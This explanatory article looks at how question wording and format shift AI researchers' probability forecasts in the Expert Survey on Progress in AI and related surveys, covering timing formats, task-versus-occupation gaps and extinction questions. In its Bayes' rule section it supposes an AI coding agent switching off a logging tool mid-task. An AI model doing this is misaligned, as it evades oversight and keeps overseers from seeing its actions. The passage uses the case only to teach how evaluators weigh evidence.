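# Framing and partition effects in surveys of AI researchers' probability judgments

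## How AI researchers are asked for probabilities

Surveys of AI researchers ask them for probabilities about the future of AI, such as when machines will outdo human workers or how likely it is that advanced AI ends in disaster. Journalists and academics cite the answers widely, but the answers depend partly on the form of the question. A framing effect occurs when people answer two versions of a question differently even though both ask for the same thing. For example, patients accept an operation more readily when the surgeon gives its survival rate as 90% than when the surgeon gives its death rate as 10%.

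The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, asked in two ways when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents got fixed-probabilities questions, which give a probability and ask for the year. These read "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. Others got fixed-years questions, which give a year and ask for the probability. These read "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, in 20 and in 40 years.

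Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions both ask about cumulative probability, the probability that an event has happened by a given time. Plotted against time, a person's cumulative probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a curve that never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. A fixed-years question gives a date and asks for the probability, while a fixed-probabilities question gives a probability and asks for the date. Both ask about the same curve, which is why *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) treats the two formats as logically equivalent except that they sample different points.

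Because the two questions cover different points on the curve, a researcher's answers to one limit, but don't fully determine, what she can consistently answer to the other. Suppose she answers the fixed-probabilities question by saying that the event has a 10% chance of happening within 8 years, a 50% chance within 25 years and a 90% chance within 60 years. To be consistent on the fixed-years question, she must give a probability between 10% and 50% for year 10, one in the same range and at least as high for year 20, and one between 50% and 90% for year 40. An answer of 30% for year 40 would contradict her earlier answer of a 50% chance by year 25.

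### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The largest body of evidence on how researchers answer such questions comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. Results from three rounds have been published. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace also counts a 2024 round, whose results were not yet out.

| Round | Authors invited | People contacted | Respondents | Response rate |
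|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

The abbreviations stand for leading machine-learning and AI conferences, except for JMLR, which is a journal. NIPS later became NeurIPS. The organisers wrote to authors individually rather than letting the survey spread by word of mouth. In 2022 they invited only half the authors because they were sharing the address list with another survey. In 2023 they found in a small pilot that offering $50 substantially raised the response rate, so they offered it to everyone. The invitation described the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress, to limit how much people's opinions affected whether they took part. While drafting new questions, the organisers had test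 respondents think aloud as they answered.

No respondent answers the whole questionnaire, because the software sends most questions to a random fraction of respondents, between 5% and 50%. For questions about timing, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, describes a random split of respondents into equal fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups. Each person keeps the same format for every timing question, to avoid confusion. Since no respondent answers both versions, researchers can compare the formats only between groups and cannot check whether an individual's answers are consistent across them. In 2022, people who had taken part in certain earlier surveys received the questions they had seen before instead of a new random selection. Those earlier questions had also been assigned at random, so this should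 have little effect on the results.

The timing questions cover narrow tasks such as folding laundry, occupations such as surgeon, HLMI, and full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed probabilities are always 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed years are usually 10, 20 and 50 years from the date of the survey, but for HLMI they are 10, 20 and 40. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) attributes the 40 to a typo. It also appears in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, and the organisers kept it in later rounds so that the rounds would be comparable. The 2017 paper gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, which does not match the questionnaire. The 40-year answer on HLMI has no direct counterpart on FAOL, where the last fixed year is 50.

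Some of the survey's questions are not about dates. One asks how good or bad the long-run impact of HLMI will be, and respondents spread 100% over five options: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. These options form a partition, which is a set of mutually exclusive options that covers all cases. Respondents are also told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so their answers are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, such as the chance of an icy road given that it snowed overnight. It can be high even when the condition is unlikely, so a respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can still give a firm answer about its impact.

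### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three points, but the survey's headline results are whole curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains why analysts do not simply report the raw answers. Half of the sample never names a year for 50%, and the other half never gives a probability for year 20 or year 40, so the two halves can be pooled only after each respondent's answers are turned into a full curve.

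In all three rounds the analysts used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its cumulative form is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ,

where t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For a respondent who has given probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, a computer searches for the k and θ that make the sum of the squared misses, (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))², as small as possible.

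Fitting a gamma curve brings in assumptions that respondents never saw. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the event may never happen. Answers of "never" in 2023 were recorded as 100 million years, though the exact figure made no difference to the results. The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but generally not three. Adamczewski found that poor fits tend to match two of the points closely and miss the third badly, and that the missed point is always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% probability by year 150, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happens partly because the squared-miss rule counts an error of five percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 99%, although near 99% it is a far larger change in the odds. These problems had little effect on the averaged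 curve, which hardly moved when Adamczewski refitted the 2023 data with a more suitable error measure, and again with flexible curves that pass through all three points.

For each future year, the analysts take the mean of the probabilities on all the individual curves. The headline date for a 50% chance is the year in which this averaged curve crosses 50%, not the average of the dates that individuals gave. If one respondent's curve is at 90% in year 20 and another's is at 10%, the average is 50%, a view that neither of them holds. Averaging the dates would not work, because a few answers in the thousands or millions of years would dominate the result. Adamczewski prefers the median curve, which is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the dates. The choice between mean and median changes the results considerably, and he says he has very little confidence that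 his own is the better one.

The published curve also combines the two timing formats. Forecasting research had already found differences between them, but there was no clear guidance on which gives more accurate predictions, so Grace and colleagues averaged over both in 2017, and later rounds did the same. Anyone looking for a framing effect therefore has to split the headline curve into one for each format or go back to the raw answers.

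### Why a difference between the groups is an effect of the question

If researchers chose their own question format, a difference in answers might reflect who chose each format. For example, people who like thinking in dates might also expect AI soon. Random assignment avoids this problem because optimists, sceptics, senior professors and people who rushed through the survey end up in each half in about equal numbers. The only systematic difference between the halves is then the question they read.

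The answers can be checked for consistency without fitting a curve. For anyone whose probability curve rises steadily, "my 50% point comes at year 20 or sooner" and "my probability for year 20 is at least 50%" mean the same thing. So if 60% of the half asked for years put their 50% point at year 20 or sooner, about 60% of the half asked for probabilities should give at least 50% for year 20. If the two percentages clearly differ, at least some people would have answered differently if given the other format.

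Two random halves of the same population usually differ somewhat by chance. In 2023, the HLMI question drew 875 usable answers in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format. With groups of that size, the standard error of a difference between two shares near one half is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone will seldom produce a gap of more than five points. Some questions in the 2022 round had only about 150 answers per version, which raises the standard error to about six points. AI Impacts warned at the time that an odd-looking difference between two such versions might be noise.

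Analysts also dropped some answers after the random split, which can in principle make the halves unequal again. They dropped percentages that fell as the years went by, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. They also dropped fixed-years answers that added up to exactly 100% if the respondent had made that error elsewhere, apparently because these people had treated the three dates as a partition. The second rule applies to only one of the two formats, but it removed just 117 of 17,793 answers in 2023, and the near-equal group sizes for HLMI suggest that the filters did not distort the comparison much.

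About 85% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey did not take part. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, the share working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. This limits how well the answers represent AI researchers in general. It does not explain a gap between the two formats, because both drew on the same unrepresentative group of volunteers.

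Randomly splitting respondents between two questions shows the combined effect of all the differences between the questions, but not which difference caused it. The two timing formats differ only a little. The HLMI and FAOL questions differ more. HLMI is about tasks and FAOL is about occupations, only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question comes after a series of questions about particular jobs.

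### From forecasts to an AI system's goals

Questions of this kind also come up when people try to work out what an AI system is aiming at. A system has aligned goals if they match what its developers and users intend, and misaligned goals if they do not. Goals are hard to inspect directly, so evaluators watch what the system does and ask how far that should change their minds. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such changes, takes a convenient form when written in odds:

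P(misaligned | behaviour) / P(aligned | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | misaligned) / P(behaviour | aligned)] × [P(misaligned) / P(aligned)]

The upright bar means "given". The last fraction is the odds before anyone saw the behaviour, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The two conditional probabilities in the middle are likelihoods. Each is the probability of the observed behaviour if a particular hypothesis about the system's goals is true. If a coin is fair, for example, the likelihood of heads is 50%. Dividing the likelihood under misaligned goals by the likelihood under aligned goals gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the behaviour should shift belief. When comparing a two-headed coin with a fair one, a single throw of heads has a likelihood ratio of 2. The two likelihoods need not add up to 100%, because each assumes a different hypothesis. Both can be tiny,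 and if they are equal, the behaviour is not evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

Suppose an AI coding agent switches off a logging tool halfway through a task. An evaluator thinks a system with misaligned goals would do this 10% of the time, and a system with aligned goals 2% of the time, perhaps because the tool was getting in the way of the work. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5. If the odds of misalignment were 1 to 99 beforehand, they are now 5 to 99, a probability of just under 5%. If a differently worded question led the same evaluator to say 4% for the aligned system, that change of two percentage points would halve the ratio and lower the final probability to about 2.5%.

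In medicine, a laboratory can measure such likelihoods by running a test on patients with a confirmed illness and on healthy people, and recording how often it comes out positive in each group. Researchers seldom have a comparable set of advanced AI systems whose goals are already known, so the two likelihoods for a contested behaviour have to come from expert judgment, and someone has to choose how to word the questions. The Expert Survey's conditional questions are about the world after HLMI, not about what a system with given goals would do, so its framing effects can be extended to these likelihoods only by analogy.

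## The gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions

Researchers asked fixed-probability questions predict advanced AI sooner than those asked fixed-year questions. Grace and colleagues found differences between the formats in every timing question of the 2016 survey and in the pilot studies before it. In 2022 and 2023, they again got systematically later predictions from the fixed-year groups.

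### How large the gap is

Grace and colleagues measured the gap in the 2016 survey with a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The outcome was the natural logarithm of the number of years until a respondent's HLMI curve reaches 50%. The factors were the question format, the respondent's gender, citation count and seniority, and the region of their first degree. The fixed-probabilities format had a coefficient of −0.34 (p = .044). If the format had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

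A coefficient on a logarithm describes a ratio. If P is the number of years in the fixed-probabilities format and Y is the number in the fixed-years format, then

ln P − ln Y = −0.34, so P / Y = e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71.

Respondents gave about 29% fewer years in the fixed-probabilities format than in the fixed-years format, for example about 28 years instead of 40. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to about 49% fewer years (standard error 0.168). The region of a respondent's first degree mattered much more. Those who had studied in North America gave nearly three times as many years as those who had studied in Asia.

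A separate 2019 survey found a gap in the same direction. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used an easier definition of the milestone, requiring machines to beat the median paid human at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. In their regression on 289 researchers, the fixed-probabilities format had a coefficient of −0.570. Since e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, researchers given that format predicted about 43% fewer years until the milestone. The paper's text gives the reduction as 57%, but 57% is the share of the years that remains. A coefficient is a good approximation of the percentage change only when it is close to zero.

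Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these regressions to note that none of the significant results would remain significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers test many factors at once. This warning matters less for question format than for the other factors, because the survey assigned formats at random and the 2016 survey had already found an effect in the same direction. The 95% interval for 2019 runs from about 17% to 61% fewer years and overlaps widely with the 2016 interval, so the effect could easily have been the same size in both surveys.

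In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format. Using only the first format would have given Grace and colleagues a headline date of about 2040, and using only the second would have given about 2057. Their published date, 2047, averages over both. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the formats did not produce that drop. It remained clear when Grace and colleagues tested it within the fixed-probabilities format alone (p = .0001), and even the fixed-years group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

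The reductions of 29%, 43% and 50% measure different things, so they do not show that the effect grew over time. The two regressions compare individual respondents on a logarithmic scale, while the 2023 figure compares the points where two averaged curves cross 50%.

The question format may also affect whether a survey shows a change of opinion. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier HLMI answers, each in the same format as before. The fixed-years answers had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = .03), but the fixed-probabilities answers had not (p = .86). A sample of 49 is too small to establish that the formats differ in this way. Still, someone using only one format could have reached opposite conclusions about whether researchers had changed their minds, depending on which format they chose.

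### The raw answers from 2023

The 17-year and 34-year figures depend on fitted and averaged curves, but the gap also appears in the raw medians, which Adamczewski published for the 2023 survey.

| Milestone | Fixed-probabilities group: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Fixed-years group: probability by each year |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% by year 10, 30% by year 20, 50% by year 40 |
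| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% by year 10, 2% by year 20, 10% by year 50 |

The fixed-probabilities group's median answers for HLMI were year 5 for a 10% chance and year 20 for a 50% chance. The fixed-years group's median reached those probabilities twice as late, at years 10 and 40. About half of the fixed-probabilities group put their 50% point at year 20 or sooner, so if framing had no effect, about half of the fixed-years group would have given at least 50% for year 20. Fewer than half did, since the group's median answer for that year was 30%.

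The most optimistic respondents in the two groups were closer together. About 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point for HLMI within 7 years, and about 15% of the fixed-years group gave a probability of at least 50% for year 10.

For FAOL, the medians conflict less sharply. One group's median reaches 10% at year 40 and the other's at year 50. The medians cannot be compared at 50% probability, because the fixed-probabilities group's median is 70 years and the fixed-years questions stop at year 50. The clearest conflict is among the optimists. About 15% of the fixed-probabilities group said that FAOL would be 90% likely within 35 years, which implies a probability of at least 90% by year 50. Only about 15% of the fixed-years group gave a probability of 60% or more for year 50.

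The medians in the table do not describe one person's curve. Suppose that three researchers answer the fixed-probabilities question as follows:

| Researcher | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 45 |

The medians are 5, 20 and 50 years, the same as for HLMI in 2023, but none of the three researchers gave all three of those answers. So it would be a mistake to say that a typical researcher thinks HLMI has a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Counting researchers at a single point, as above for year 20, avoids this problem.

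The gap also appears for milestones that researchers expect much sooner, such as AI being able to do the job of a retail salesperson. In Adamczewski's analysis of that question, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put their 50% point in 2043 or earlier. For 2073, the median fixed-years answer was 90%, while more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put their 90% point before then. Answers also varied widely within the fixed-years group, where the middle half for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%.

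### A survey in which the midpoint did not move

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public. The survey used both formats to ask when an AI system will first have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. One randomly assigned group gave the probability that such a system exists in 2024, 2034 and 2100. The other gave the years in which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

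In the fixed-years format, AI researchers' own median forecasts were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. In the fixed-probabilities format, they were 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what the median AI researcher would say. The researchers' median guess for 2034 was 50%, twice the actual median, but it doesn't belong in a comparison of the formats because it is a belief about colleagues' forecasts.

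To compare the formats, the analysts fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and took the year in which it reached 50%. They found no significant difference between the formats (p = .882, with researchers and the public combined). The curves did have different shapes, however. The table gives the average probability on the AI researchers' curves:

| Year | Fixed-years format | Fixed-probabilities format |
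|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 36% | 26% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% |

Before about 2050, the fixed-years group gave a higher probability to AI having subjective experience than the fixed-probabilities group, and after 2050 it gave a lower one. In the HLMI data, the fixed-years group's predictions were later at the midpoint too. The fixed-years format therefore does not always produce later predictions.

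Part of the difference at late dates may come from how Dreksler and colleagues handled the possibility that AI will never have subjective experience. The AI researchers they surveyed gave this an average probability of 29% when asked directly. Someone who assigns 29% to "never" can answer the fixed-years question by giving 71% or less for 2100, but cannot name a year by which the probability reaches 90%. The fixed-probabilities question had no "never" option, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts in that format too early. They also excluded answers of year 9999 or later, which removed very late answers from the fixed-probabilities group only. Neither choice explains why the fixed-years group gave higher probabilities for the next decade.

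### Possible causes

Zhang and colleagues leave the cause of the gap to future research. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right.

**Anchoring** is people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen or started from. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

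A fixed-years question shows the respondent 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years, and these numbers could act as anchors in either direction. Respondents might infer that progress takes decades and give lower probabilities for the early years. Or they might infer that the event should be likely by the last year listed and give a higher probability for that year. For FAOL, at least, respondents felt little pressure to give high probabilities, since their median answer for year 50 was only 10%.

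A clean test would randomly assign respondents to see different years. The years vary across the survey questions, but not at random. The HLMI and FAOL questions have different last years, but they also concern different events, and their headline forecasts are about 70 years apart. Zhang and colleagues replaced the 10, 20 and 50 years of the 2016 milestone questions with 1, 5 and 10 years. But they also changed the wording from milestones being feasible to being "achieved and made public", so either change could explain a difference in the answers.

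The gap may arise because the two questions lead respondents to start from different points. A respondent asked for a year may start from the present and move forward until the date seems late enough. A respondent asked for a probability may start from 0%, because the event has not happened yet, and move up until the number seems high enough. If people tend to stop too soon, the first respondent names a year that is too early and the second names a probability that is too low. For example, suppose two researchers would both, after long reflection, give HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years. One is asked when the chance reaches 50% and stops at 20 years, while the other is asked for the probability within 30 years and stops at 35%. Their answers differ in the same direction as the real HLMI data, although they hold the same view.

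This explanation correctly predicts the direction of the HLMI gap, but it doesn't fit the survey on subjective experience, where the fixed-years group gave higher probabilities for the near future. On average, researchers in that group gave a 12% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed.

Part of the gap may come from sceptics' reluctance to name distant dates. A sceptic who gets a fixed-years question can type 0% or 1%. To express the same view in the fixed-probabilities format, the sceptic may have to write "300 years", which can seem absurdly precise or hard to defend. Some sceptics may instead write a rounder, nearer number such as 50 or 100, which makes their whole group look more optimistic.

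In 2023, about 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 90% point for FAOL 500 or more years away, so some respondents clearly weren't reluctant to name distant dates. The retail salesperson question is stronger evidence against reluctance as the explanation, because the gap was still large even though almost nobody had to name a distant date. Most of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point within 20 years. Reluctance may contribute to the gap for HLMI and FAOL, but it can't be the whole cause.

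Some respondents may avoid giving high probabilities, even for events they consider almost certain. The fixed-years format requires them to come up with these numbers themselves, while the fixed-probabilities format supplies the 90% and asks only for a year. Such reluctance would help to explain the late-date answers about retail salespeople and subjective experience. A pull towards an even split between "it will happen" and "it won't" would also lower the probabilities for late dates, but it would raise those for early dates as well. However, more than a quarter of the fixed-years group were willing to express certainty, giving a 100% chance that AI could do the retail salesperson's job by 2073.

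Fixed-years questions ask for cumulative probabilities, but some respondents may misread them and give only the probability that the event happens between one listed year and the next. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first 10 years, a 20% chance in the next 10 and a 30% chance in the 20 years after that. The correct answers for years 10, 20 and 40 are 20%, 40% and 70%. If the researcher enters 20%, 20% and 30% instead, the answers will wrongly suggest that the researcher expects HLMI much later. The filters in the 2023 analysis would not catch this mistake, because the answers never fall and do not add up to 100%. It is unclear how many respondents make this mistake.

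The fixed-probability questions about narrow tasks describe the three levels as a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%). Someone who pays more attention to "small chance" than to "10%" might think of a remote possibility and name a very early year. This could affect answers at the 10% level, but "even chance" is hard to misunderstand, and the HLMI question gives only the percentages.

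### Which format is more accurate

Neither format is known to give more accurate forecasts of AI. The averaged HLMI forecasts of 17 and 34 years cannot both be right for the same group of people and the same event. But we can't tell from the gap which is closer to the truth, or whether both are far off.

Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting research, which includes Wallsten and colleagues (2016) and a 2013 conference paper by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore. In a laboratory experiment, Abbas and colleagues (2008) found that people did slightly but consistently better when they gave probabilities for fixed values than when they gave values for fixed probabilities. The same result for dates would favour the fixed-years format. But a small advantage in a laboratory is weak evidence about forecasts of unprecedented events decades away, because people may go wrong for different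 reasons.

Research fields differ in which format they use, so common practice doesn't settle which is better. According to Grace and colleagues, psychologists who study forecasting usually fix the years, while earlier surveys on the arrival of HLMI had fixed the probabilities. If an older survey used only fixed probabilities and a newer one averages both formats, the newer one may show later dates even if opinions have not changed.

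A more direct approach is to score the forecasts once milestones happen, as Zhang and colleagues began to do. In aggregate, the 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would match a set of Atari benchmarks by late 2033, and DeepMind's Agent57 did so in March 2020. They put the 50% point for winning at poker in mid-2021, and Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players in July 2019. Both milestones came before the forecast dates, which might seem to favour the question format that produces earlier dates.

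An early check that looks only at milestones already reached will mostly find ones that came sooner than expected. It is fairer to compare the number of milestones that respondents expected by a certain date with the number reached. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four would be reached by the start of 2022, with a 95% range from one to seven. Two were, which is consistent with the forecasts and does not show that they were too late. The count also ends before the rapid progress in language models of the following years, and it combines fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. A useful test would score the two formats separately, on many milestones and over a longer period.

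### The format of later surveys

More recent surveys do not always follow either format exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists then said when they expected that agreement, assuming it comes before 2100.

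The first question asks for the probability of AGI before a fixed year, 2100, and the median expert answered 80%. The second assumes that AGI arrives by then, and its answers are years at fixed probabilities. The median years were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. This design lets sceptics express their doubts in the first answer, so they don't have to invent a date for something they think may never happen.

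The headline date is also easy to misread, because 2050 is the 50% point only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. For someone who gave exactly the median answers, the overall probability of AGI would be 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, so their overall 50% point would fall between those years.

An earlier wave, from November and December 2025, also included a timing question with answers at fixed probabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert gave a 5% chance that three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2032. The institute did not report a comparison between randomly assigned groups given different formats in either wave, so the results give no new estimate of the gap.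 They are also hard to compare with the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, because the question formats, definitions and respondents differ. This is true even of the two close dates, 2050 for the AGI question and 2047 for the 2023 HLMI question.

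## Similar outcomes that receive different probabilities

Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions ask about the same event in two ways. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI also asks random groups of researchers about events whose descriptions differ slightly, such as machines doing all tasks and machines doing all occupations. The answers may reasonably differ. But when one event includes or brings about another, their probabilities can be consistently ranked in only one order, and researchers' answers are sometimes in the opposite order.

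### All tasks and all occupations

HLMI requires machines to outperform human workers at "every task", and FAOL requires the same for "any occupation". In both cases respondents should consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

Occupations consist of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, decides whether to operate, operates, and oversees the recovery. Coordinating these activities is also a task. Once machines can do every task, it seems they can perform every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier if machines mastered every paid job before some task that nobody is paid to do.

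Researchers nevertheless expect FAOL decades after HLMI. Grace and colleagues give these dates for the three published rounds:

| Round | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

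The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger than the gap between timing formats. Counting from 2023, the wait for a 50% chance is 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL, almost four times as long, whereas the fixed-years format only doubled the wait for HLMI. The raw medians from 2023 also show the gap between HLMI and FAOL within each format.

The choice of question also affects the apparent trend. From 2016 to 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later. Some of that movement may be noise, because only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023. Noise is a poor explanation, though, for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, which was at least 69 years in every round.

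Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They call it a framing effect only to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and respondents may not think of them that way.

The HLMI question's assumption that science continues without major disruption should make its dates earlier, but it cannot account for much of the gap. Suppose a researcher holds both of the median fixed-years views for year 20, a 30% chance of HLMI if nothing disrupts science and a 2% chance of FAOL overall. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, then

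2% ≥ P(no major disruption) × 30%, so P(no major disruption) ≤ 2/30 ≈ 7%.

The researcher would have to be at least 93% sure of a major disruption to science, and few people are likely to believe that.

The questions that come before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last automated, and estimate a date for that too. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just predicted that mathematicians won't be automated for a century cannot consistently give an earlier date for FAOL. The HLMI group never has to think of the hardest task. Asking a random group the FAOL question on its own would show how much of the gap comes from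 the earlier questions.

A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in 5 years, it would need another 15 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is probably too long, because 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. This is only weak evidence that the FAOL answers are the outliers, because human-level performance in half of AI's research areas is much easier to reach than human-level performance on every task.

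### Three questions about extinction

HLMI and FAOL leave room for argument about whether one implies the other. The survey's extinction questions leave less. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording:

- The general question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome.
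- The loss-of-control question asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it.
- The 100-year question repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years".

The loss-of-control and 100-year questions each cover part of what the general question covers, so a researcher whose answers are consistent cannot give either one a higher probability than the general question. Suppose she thinks there is a 6% chance that AI ends humanity because nobody can control it, and a 4% chance that it does so because people use it to make something like an engineered virus. She should answer 10% to the general question and 6% to the loss-of-control question. If she expects 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk to fall within the next century, she should answer 8% to the 100-year question.

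| Question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Share answering at least 10%, 2023 | Respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Loss of control | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| Within 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |

The 100-year answers are lower than the general ones, as they should be. The six-point difference between the shares is about 2.5 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. But the loss-of-control answers are higher than the general ones on every measure in the table. People commit what psychologists call a conjunction fallacy when they rate a specific scenario as more probable than a broader one that includes it.

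The medians exaggerate the difference between the answers to the two questions. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% at about the point where half of the respondents answer 10% or more. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the loss-of-control question, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) had already called the order of the medians in the 2022 data weird. She thought it might be chance, because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. The 2022 samples (149 and 162 answers) were also too small to rule out chance.

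The 2023 samples allow a better test. The standard error of the four-point difference between the shares is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 661) ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

The difference is therefore 1.7 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least this large about 9% of the time. The evidence from the means is stronger, because they differ by 3.2 points and the standard error is at most about 1.6 points. It would be that large only if answers were as spread out as the published figures allow, with nearly everyone answering 0%, 10% or 100%. Real answers are surely less extreme, so the difference between the means is probably not due to chance.

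Asking only whether the difference could be zero is also a lenient test. A consistent group would give the two questions equal probabilities only if it thought that loss of control was the only way AI could end humanity. In the same survey, however, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. If respondents attributed three-quarters of the extinction risk to loss of control, for example, the mean answer to the loss-of-control question should have been about 12%, but it was 19%. Naming a cause seems to have raised the probability, unless some respondents assumed that control would be lost and judged only what would follow.

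The largest difference in the table, ten points or 3.7 standard errors, is between the question about loss of control and the one about the next 100 years. The answers are not inconsistent, because a person could reasonably give either outcome the higher probability. AI might escape human control in 200 years, and AI under human control might kill everyone within 50 years.

Grace and colleagues describe the extinction answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the share of researchers who see a substantial risk. On each extinction question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome in the survey's five-option question. But someone who quotes only the median will report either 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

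### Percentages and odds

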